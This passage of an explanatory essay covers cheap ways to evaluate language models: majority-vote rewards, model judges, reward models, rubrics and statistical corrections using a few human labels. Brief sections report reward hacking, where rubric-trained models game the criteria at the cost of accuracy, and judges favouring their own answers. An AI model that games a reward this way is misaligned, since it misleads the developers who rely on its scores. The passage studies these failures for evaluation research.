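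Comparing voting with the best model is also a little unfair, because identifying the best model requires labels. A firm without labels might reasonably prefer to use the vote.

### Using majority votes as training rewards

Developers can also train a model on its own votes. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model answers an unlabelled question many times, the system treats the most common answer as correct, and training reinforces the attempts that gave it. This often makes the model more accurate, not just more confident in its existing answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which the majority answer of a small mathematics model went from 66.4% to 85.2% correct on a standard set of problems.

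They attribute this to the model learning from many questions at once. Each training step combines the adjustments from a whole batch, and a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Correct votes tend to push the model in a common direction, while wrong votes push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

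Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. The direction of the update didn't change when they flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, but it did when they flipped the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones. The number of wrong votes therefore matters less than whether they have something in common. Training on true labels still ended with better results.

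The method can fail badly if training continues too long. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, maximising this reward drives the probability of the answer the model gives most often to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found that when two answers start with nearly equal probability, chance in the first few rounds of sampling largely determines which one becomes dominant. They kept training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and the dominant answer did not change on any of them.

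Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried majority-vote training on several small models. Only those with extra mathematical training made lasting gains. One general model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. This fits the explanation by Wilson and colleagues, who expect problems when training repeats the same questions until errors build up. Giving every question the same answer is also an error common to all of them, so it doesn't cancel out.

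Training with voting rewards also weakens agreement as a check. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared voting rewards with true labels on competition mathematics. Agreement between the model's answers rose much faster under voting, without a matching gain in accuracy. The trained model would look more reliable on any test of consistency, including measures of incoherence, even where it had only learned to repeat its mistakes.

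## How model judges and rubrics stand in for people

Catching a mistake that every sample shares requires a standard for good answers from outside the samples, and people are the obvious source. Because people are slow and expensive, developers instead use a language model prompted to give a verdict, a reward model trained on people's past choices, or a rubric whose criteria a model checks one by one.

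### What goes in and what comes out

A *prompted judge* is an ordinary language model with grading instructions. It can score one answer to a question, often from 1 to 10, or choose between two. The prompt for pairs in *TrustJudge* (2025) is typical. The model must consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and write a short explanation before giving a verdict of A, B or tie. Some prompts also include a reference answer.

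Choosing between two answers is often easier than scoring one, because several decent memos may all get an 8. But a choice doesn't show whether either memo is good enough to send, and comparing every pair takes a lot of work, since eight memos make 28 pairs.

A *reward model*, such as the one in *LitBench*, is usually a language model that returns a single score instead of text. Each training example has a prompt $x$, the answer a person preferred, $y_w$, and the answer they rejected, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$:

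$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the preferred memo scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model assigns the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. If readers split 70 to 30 over a pair, the difference that minimizes the average loss is about 0.85, whether some readers were careless or their tastes differ.

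A reward model reproduces the preferences in its training data, whether or not other readers share them. People can also prefer a wrong answer. Frick, Li and colleagues test for both problems in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, using 16,038 human preferences and a separate set of 81,760 responses whose correctness a program can verify.

A *rubric* splits the verdict into separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a model decide whether an answer meets each criterion, then combine the results. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion,

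$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria that describe a mistake to avoid get 0.9.

### A bad memo with full marks

Here is a plausible rubric for the memo about lost customers, written from the manager's question alone and using those weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
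| Gives the number of lost customers, matching the database | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the main reason customers left | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Supports that reason with figures from the support tickets | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Breaks the losses down by region | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes a departing customer word for word | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids figures that aren't in the firm's data | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

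According to Memo A, the firm lost 1,236 customers, 700 in the North and 536 in the South, mainly because of the April price rise. The memo adds that 40% of the departing customers who contacted support complained about price, and it quotes one of them. It scores 4.6 out of 4.6, or 1.00, although its explanation is probably wrong.

Memo B gives the same count, breakdown and quotation. But it also says that the tickets can't explain the losses, because three-quarters of the departing customers never wrote in. It adds that customers whose price stayed the same left at the same rate as those whose price changed. Memo B is the more useful memo, and it scores 2.9 out of 4.6, or 0.63.

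Memo A still wins, by 0.82 to 0.70, after we add an essential criterion that the memo compare departure rates between customers who faced the price rise and those who didn't, because the rubric still rewards it for naming a reason. *Rubricon* (2026) recommends giving a criterion a minor weight, or leaving it out, if an answer could fully meet it and still be wrong about the central question. Under that rule, only the customer count and the new comparison keep their weights. With the other weights cut to 0.3, Memo B wins by 0.83 to 0.71.

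*RubricArmor* (2026) describes similar gaps in rubrics that a model writes directly from a user's request. These rubrics can omit a criterion that the request depends on or state it too loosely, and a poor answer then gets full marks.

### When judging is easier than producing

These methods are more useful if a model can recognise better work than it usually produces. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues tested this on short fiction with two small models in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026). Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the pick with five other stories the model had written for that prompt. The pick won more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The win rate rose with the number of stories and was higher for the larger model.

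Judging stories is easier than writing a good one, because a judge only has to compare the stories on the page instead of searching through many possible ones. This advantage shrinks when the judge has to work out the answer for itself. One question in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The benchmark's reference answer, written by GPT-4, makes a sign error and gives the area as 0 instead of 3, and a judge that made the same error would reject every correct answer.

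### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much it matters whether a judge knows the answer. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, corrected 15 faulty reference answers, and worked with experts to write 160 new questions on business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

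Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they had to pick the correct response from a pair that contained exactly one. They saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The judges worked with no reference answer, with an answer they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. These are the values of Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement) between the two strongest judges and the analysts:

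| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, questions it answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, questions it answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it answered correctly | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
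| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it answered wrongly | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Letting the judge write its own reference helped a lot on questions the judge could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, agreement was close to chance, and the drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error. The combined results hide this difference, so a self-written reference seems to help overall. A human-written reference almost closed the gap between the two groups.

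A judge is therefore weakest on questions it can't answer itself, and a good overall score can hide this if most of the questions are easy for it. This is a serious problem for grading new models, because the hardest questions are often the ones that separate them. All these judges are old. Current models could probably answer most of the 200 questions, but as judges they would have the same difficulty with harder ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* adds that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

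The benefit of human references may be somewhat overstated, because the analysts had used the same references to mark the responses. A judge that followed a reference would tend to agree with the analysts even where the reference was imperfect. Still, Su and colleagues also found high agreement with people (kappa above 0.81) when they gave strong models an expert's answer to compare against.

Krumdick and colleagues report that a small judge given good references can beat a large one that writes its own. When judges graded one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 using human references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 using its own. But when judges compared pairs of responses, GPT-4o was ahead, 0.64 to 0.56.

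Experts may not have to write the references themselves, since checking a model's answer takes less work. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached a kappa of 0.61 using its human-checked answers as references and 0.69 using human-written ones, a difference within the margin of error. The check matters because deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, well below the 0.46 that judges reached with no reference.

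### Order, length and a preference for one's own work

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality, the best known being the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even, but Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in 69% of its verdicts. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem.

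Newer model judges are mostly less affected by the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared how often verdicts changed when the answers swapped places with how often they changed when the same prompt was repeated. Swapping changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than repeating did for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 more for five judges from 2026.

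The effect of order depends on the task, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only slightly biased in the tests by Norman and colleagues. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 908 of its verdicts, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models often picked the better of two research designs in one order but not in the other. The usual correction is to ask in both orders and either treat a split verdict as a tie or average the two scores, which doubles the number of model calls.

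Early model judges tended to rate longer answers higher. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for every judge, but an overall correlation near zero can hide effects in particular cases. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five judges from 2026 switched away from it more often than chance would explain. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because padding can make an answer worse. Developers who correct for length usually compare answers of similar length or estimate statistically what the verdict would have been at equal length. A correction designed for judges that favor longer answers could increase the bias of judges that penalize them.

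Model judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models showed this preference, including those whose answers the others ranked low. It remained when the researchers removed the grading criteria, and naming the models reduced it only slightly.

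The comparison controls for quality because every judge ranks the same text. It doesn't prove that the judge is wrong about its own answer, since no doctor ranked the answers in this test.

Excluding a model from judging its own work only partly prevents favoritism. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from the same family. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families. A mixed panel should reduce the effect of each model's preference for its own work, but it can't remove mistakes that all the models share.

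*Typed decision models*, a new kind of judge, return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues found that they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and were nearly as accurate on ordinary comparisons. But answer order and emotional language biased all eight that they tested. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Largely the same prompts also misled ordinary judges, so combining the two kinds would add little independent evidence.

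A judge's published agreement figure is a poor guide to how it will do on a new task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on a benchmark of objectively correct answers. Norman and colleagues also warn that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance can't alone explain so large a difference, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the difference probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out.

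### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model as well as to grade it. They had a language model write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, usually from a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric lists the formula and the safe dose as essential criteria, and explaining why the first dose is only partial as an important one.

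They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the *explicit* version, a judge marks each criterion and a program calculates the weighted sum. In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored well.

The implicit version did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's direct scores, without a rubric or a reference, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence because GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is harder to attribute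 to the model learning to write answers that the judge scores highly.

A further experiment trained on part of HealthBench and tested on another part, which helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference | 32.0% |
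| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the gain. A model could write a rubric about as useful as the human one, but only if it had a reference answer. The weights mattered less than expected, and in another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional didn't lower the score.

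Rubrics helped small judges most. With Qwen 7B as the judge, direct scoring produced the weakest trained model of any judge tested, but rubrics produced one that nearly matched those of larger judges. This makes sense, because a small model may be unable to supply the right dose but can check whether an answer includes "about 150". *FrontierFinance* (2026) found a similar benefit on financial tasks, where a rubric raised a judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the judge without a rubric.

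Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model they were training as the judge, rather than a stronger model. The copy compared the model's new answers in pairs, and an answer's reward on a criterion was the share of comparisons it won. They began with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps. The newest always received half of the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. They changed the criteria to try to stop the model from learning tricks that satisfied one fixed rubric.

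Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original Qwen3-4B in 70.5% of comparisons. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, so the difference was often clear. On an automated fiction benchmark, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, and a version trained using pairwise judging with a fixed rubric won 69.6%, so most of the improvement in fiction came from comparing answers in pairs. On HealthBench, introducing criteria gradually mattered more, probably because a judge can score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" without comparing two answers.

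### Who writes the criteria

Motwani and colleagues say their method needs no new data or human annotations, but a person still had to choose the criteria. For HealthBench, they used 13 general criteria based on the benchmark's rubrics, which doctors wrote. The model learned without new verdicts from doctors because those criteria already contained some of the doctors' judgment about what matters.

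The other methods also depend on human judgment, though this is easy to overlook. When a model writes a rubric from a reference answer, the rubric depends on whoever wrote or approved the reference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, using pairs of answers in which the preferred one is known. The human judgment is in the choices between answers, as it is for a reward model.

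Without any such source, a rubric can be clear and still wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), one model-written set of criteria was based on the premise that a video clip was humorous, although the clip was labeled not humorous. Later criteria for the same clip contradicted each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

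A better judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model trained on rubrics that mostly listed things an answer should contain. Its answers won when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers as a whole. The answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The judges applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria left out most of what got worse.

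Experts can reduce such omissions by working out what the user wants before they write any criteria. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the rubric writers first read several answers and restate the user's intention in their own words. Without this step, a rubric for the request "improve my Spanish" may reward lists of beginner vocabulary, even if the context shows that the user is well past that stage.

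This work could be worthwhile for the firm. An analyst might spend an afternoon writing a rubric that can then grade every quarterly memo, which costs far less than having an expert read each draft. But a missing criterion affects every memo the rubric grades, not just one as a careless reader's mistake would. The analyst who added the comparison of departure rates after the price rise would also need to revisit the rubric next quarter, when customers may be leaving because of a broken feature that none of the criteria cover.

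## How far a few human labels can correct a cheap score

Someone who reads a sample of the graded memos can estimate how far off the judge's grades are and use that to correct the average grade of the rest. How much this helps depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the reader's and on how much each grade costs.

### What a label costs

For the search evaluation TREC-8, assessors judged more than 86,000 pooled documents on 50 topics. According to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, this took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document.

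Judging code takes more time and reviewers who are harder to find. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers carried out nearly 5,100 reviews for the benchmark. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks labelled by OpenAI's team. OpenAI dropped a task if even one of its three reviewers found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Such a strict rule also removes sound tasks. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of them by mistake, 27% are lost. OpenAI accepted that loss to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

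Labels from specialists are the most expensive. The experts in GDPval needed over an hour for each comparison, so at $100 an hour a single verdict would cost more than $100. The same specialists can also be hard to get again. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate language models on executive decisions, notes that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the original experts become unavailable.

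A model's verdict is usually much cheaper than a human's. In 2023 *JudgeLM* paid about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. In a ranking test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a frontier model found all the top items for a total of about 42 cents. The paper warns that hidden reasoning and price changes make such figures a snapshot. Large evaluations can still get expensive, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because of its cost.

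The model is thousands of times cheaper than a specialist, but GPT-4 in 2023 was only about four times cheaper than a TREC-8 assessor.

### Why the judge's average misleads

Suppose the firm has a model summarise 3,000 support tickets, and the manager wants to know what share of the summaries are accurate. A model judge passes 77% of them. If $p$ is the true share of accurate summaries, and $s$ and $f$ are again the shares of right and wrong ones that pass, the judge's pass rate is

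$$a = ps + (1-p)f.$$

The share of answers a judge passes equals the model's true accuracy $p$ only by luck. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It passes 60% of answers from a model that is right half the time and 84% from one that is right 90% of the time, so a 40-point improvement appears as 24 points. The judge's pass rate is correct only for a model that is right exactly 75% of the time.

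A judge puts models in the right order if its two rates are the same for every model. When the rates differ, it can completely reverse the order of models that are better than it is, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose the key to 100 yes-or-no questions is the judge's own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 questions right and 5 of the other 20. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the others. Where the judge is wrong, a model agrees with it only by being wrong too, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Dorner and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B judge the ten best models on a multiple-choice benchmark. It was right on 79% of the questions, and its ranking was badly scrambled.

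Even a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order when they are almost 30 points apart. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart, the judge would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time on both models.

### Correcting for known error rates

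To correct the judge, the firm picks 100 of the 3,000 summaries at random and has a careful reader check them against the tickets.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 67 | 9 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 21 |

The reader accepted 70 summaries, and the judge passed 67 of those, so $s$ is about 0.96. The judge also passed 9 of the 30 that the reader rejected, so $f$ is 0.30. Solving the formula for the pass rate gives the true share:

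$$p = \frac{a - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.77 - 0.30}{0.96 - 0.30} \approx 0.71.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges and show how to calculate a margin of error that accounts for the uncertainty in both $s$ and $f$.

In this example the margin is about 9 points either way, no better than that of the reader's 100 verdicts alone, which give 70%. Most of the uncertainty comes from $f$, because the reader found only 30 inaccurate summaries to estimate it from. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot sample to find out which of the two rates needs more labels.

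They also work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If $s$ and $1-f$ are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where the model is right half the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Some of the shortfall may be due to differences in taste between voters, which no judge could predict. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

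### Correcting by the average difference

The reader's 100 labels contain information that this correction doesn't use. They are a random sample, so the 70% acceptance rate is already an estimate of the answer. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's average on all the items and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones:

$$\hat{p} = \underbrace{\bar{J}_N}_{\text{judge, all } N \text{ items}} + \underbrace{(\bar{H}_n - \bar{J}_n)}_{\text{human minus judge, } n \text{ labelled items}}.$$

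On the labelled summaries, the judge passed 76 and the reader accepted 70, a difference of 6 points. Subtracting this from 77% gives a corrected figure of 71%, with a margin of about 7 points instead of 9. The margin is smaller because the reader and the judge usually agree, so the difference between them varies less from one summary to the next than the reader's verdicts do.

With a bad judge the difference varies more than the verdicts, and this correction is worse than human labels alone. The usual remedy, which Dorner and colleagues describe, is to multiply every judge score by a weight $\lambda$:

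$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \bar{H}_n + \lambda(\bar{J}_N - \bar{J}_n).$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain version and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than the human average. In practice the firm has to estimate the weight from the same labels, which makes the result slightly less precise. The finding on Chatbot Arena therefore reflects a weakness of one correction and doesn't show that the judges were useless.

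### When the labelled items come from somewhere else

Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled items to be a random sample of the population the judge scores. A firm breaks this assumption if it labels last year's tickets, or only the short ones, or summaries by a different model.

In one of the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the judge again passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half of the test answers are right. The judge therefore passes 60% of the test answers, so the correction should be −10 points. But if three-quarters of the labelled answers are right, the judge's pass rate on them happens to match the true 75%, so the correction is zero and the final figure stays at 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 50%, because it depends only on $s$ and $f$, which haven't changed.

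*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected scores can be badly wrong when a developer measures $s$ and $f$ on one model and reuses them for another. The correction divides by $s - f$, so it magnifies any mismatch between the two models' rates. If the borrowed rates predict the judge's pass rate 3 points too high, the corrected score is off by 5 points when $s - f$ is 0.6, and by 17 points when it is 0.18.

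Both situations occur in practice. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge two older models on multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, $s - f$ was 0.67 and 0.64 for the two models, so sharing the rates was fairly safe. In biology, it was 0.53 and 0.18. In one comparison with shared rates, the corrected scores ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. In a simulation with a weak judge, sharing the rates could produce a larger error than not correcting at all.

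Fiedler advises measuring $s - f$ separately for each model before sharing anything, but that requires labels for each model, which uses up much of the saving. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. They can adjust the judge's average score to match what the labellers would have given, but if the labellers share a mistake, as the annotators of SQL benchmarks often did, the corrected score contains it too.

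### Dividing a budget between people and the judge

To see how many human labels are worth buying, we can rescale the judge's scores to predict the human verdicts as well as possible. Each human verdict is then the sum of a predicted part and a remainder. Let $v$ be the variance of the human verdicts and $r$ their correlation with the judge's scores, which is 0 if the scores don't help predict the verdicts and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The predicted part has variance $r^2v$, and the remainder has variance $(1-r^2)v$.

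The firm can average the predicted part over all $N$ judged items, but it sees the remainder only on the $n$ items that people label. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx v\left[\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{N}\right].$$

Here $N$ includes the labelled items. Let a human label cost $c_h$ and a judgment $c_j$. At the best split, the last dollar spent on labels reduces the variance by as much as the last dollar spent on judgments:

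$$\frac{1-r^2}{c_h n^2} = \frac{r^2}{c_j N^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-r^2)\,c_j}{r^2\,c_h}}.$$

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general rule that reduces to this one for a rescaled judge.

Suppose a human label costs $10, a judgment costs 1 cent and the budget is $1,000. If the judge's scores correlate with the human labels at 0.7, about what the firm's judge achieved, the best split is 97 labels and 3,000 judgments, with the judgments taking only about $30. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from 184 human labels, whereas spending the whole budget on labels would buy 100.

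| Correlation | Human labels | Judgments | Equivalent human labels | Equivalent of 100 labels with free, unlimited judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99 | 985 | 108 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 1,790 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 97 | 3,010 | 184 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 94 | 6,130 | 464 | 526 |

A more accurate judge that raised the correlation from 0.7 to 0.9 would multiply the value of the budget by two and a half (first column), while a cheaper judge would hardly help at these prices (last column). A developer would therefore do better to pay for a stronger judge, or for good reference answers, than for more judgments.

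When human labels are cheap, a judge may not be worth paying for. With $k = c_j/c_h$, the same formulas show that it beats spending everything on people only if

$$r > \frac{2\sqrt{k}}{1+k}.$$

If a human label costs $10 and a judgment costs 1 cent, the threshold is about 0.06, so almost any judge helps at least slightly. If a label costs 17 cents, as at TREC-8, and a judgment costs 4 cents, as with GPT-4 in 2023, the threshold is about 0.78.

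Agreement between a judge and people is a poor substitute for their correlation. If a model is right half the time and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, 85% agreement means a correlation of 0.7. But if the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes 90% of right answers ($s = 0.9$) and 60% of wrong ones ($f = 0.6$) also has 85% agreement, yet its correlation with people is only 0.27, so it would save almost no human labels.

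### The factor-of-two limit

A correlation $r$ of 0.7 is close to the best developers can hope for when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, then $r^2$ is at most 0.5. With unlimited judging, $n$ human labels are as useful as $n/(1-r^2)$ labels without the judge, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

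Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 of the 100. In the best case, all 10 mistakes are rejections of right answers, so the judge catches every wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are right. Here $r^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge accepts all 100 answers, including the 10 wrong ones. Its verdicts are then useless, even though it agrees with people 90% of the time, because it gives right and wrong answers the same verdict.

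The condition is therefore easier to meet than it sounds. A program that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth exactly as often as the model is right. If the model scores 95%, a judge with 94% agreement is less accurate than that program.

Better statistical methods can't overcome the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method is more precise than weighted prediction-powered inference. They extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for that method. In their experiments on two benchmarks, the gain from pass-or-fail judging was usually well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These models are all old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so the same limit applies to a newer pair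 in the same position.

There are several ways around this limit, and the most important is to find tasks where judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with a fifth as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to ten. A good reference answer can give a judge this advantage, but if people write a new one for every item, each item again requires paid human work.

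Developers can also reuse error rates from earlier models. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, because it covers only methods that stay unbiased whatever the judge does, but the method relies on the assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. The limit matters less for a firm that only wants to know whether a small, cheap model is good enough, since it can use a much better model as the judge.

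I find it hard to see the limit as a reason to avoid model judges.

 Halving a bill for expert labels is a large saving, but the firm still has to pay for the other half.

### Choosing which items people label

So far the labelled items have been a random sample. People could instead label mainly the items where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, do this for search with a method called LARA. Soboroff, who had argued against letting models make relevance judgments, is one of the four authors. The method works as follows:

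1. A model gives each document a probability for every relevance grade.
2. A person labels the document for which the two most likely grades are closest together.
3. A simple statistical model learns from the labels so far how the model's probabilities relate to human verdicts, and adjusts all the probabilities.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out, and every remaining document gets its most likely grade after adjustment.

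They tested LARA on old TREC collections that people had already judged in full. The table shows Kendall's tau between the ranking of 131 systems from each method and the ranking from all 86,829 human judgments at TREC-8:

| Method | 170 labels | 680 labels | 2,700 labels | 10,900 labels | 43,400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, starting from the top results | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
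| People label random documents, model labels the rest | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| People label the model's least certain documents, without adjustment | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| LARA | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The model alone reached 0.79. With small budgets, nearly all of LARA's advantage comes from the adjustment in step 3. Replacing 170 of the model's grades with human ones changes almost nothing, but using those labels to correct the other 86,000 grades helps a lot. LARA also ranked individual systems more fairly. The model alone ranked one system 99 places too low, while with LARA and 2,700 labels no system was more than 36 places too low.

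The gains were much smaller on two later collections, where the model alone already reached about 0.95. Changing the prompt could also matter as much as adding hundreds of labels. One alternative prompt raised the model's tau without labels from 0.79 to 0.87 on TREC-8 but lowered it slightly on TREC-7, so a developer would need labels to choose between prompts.

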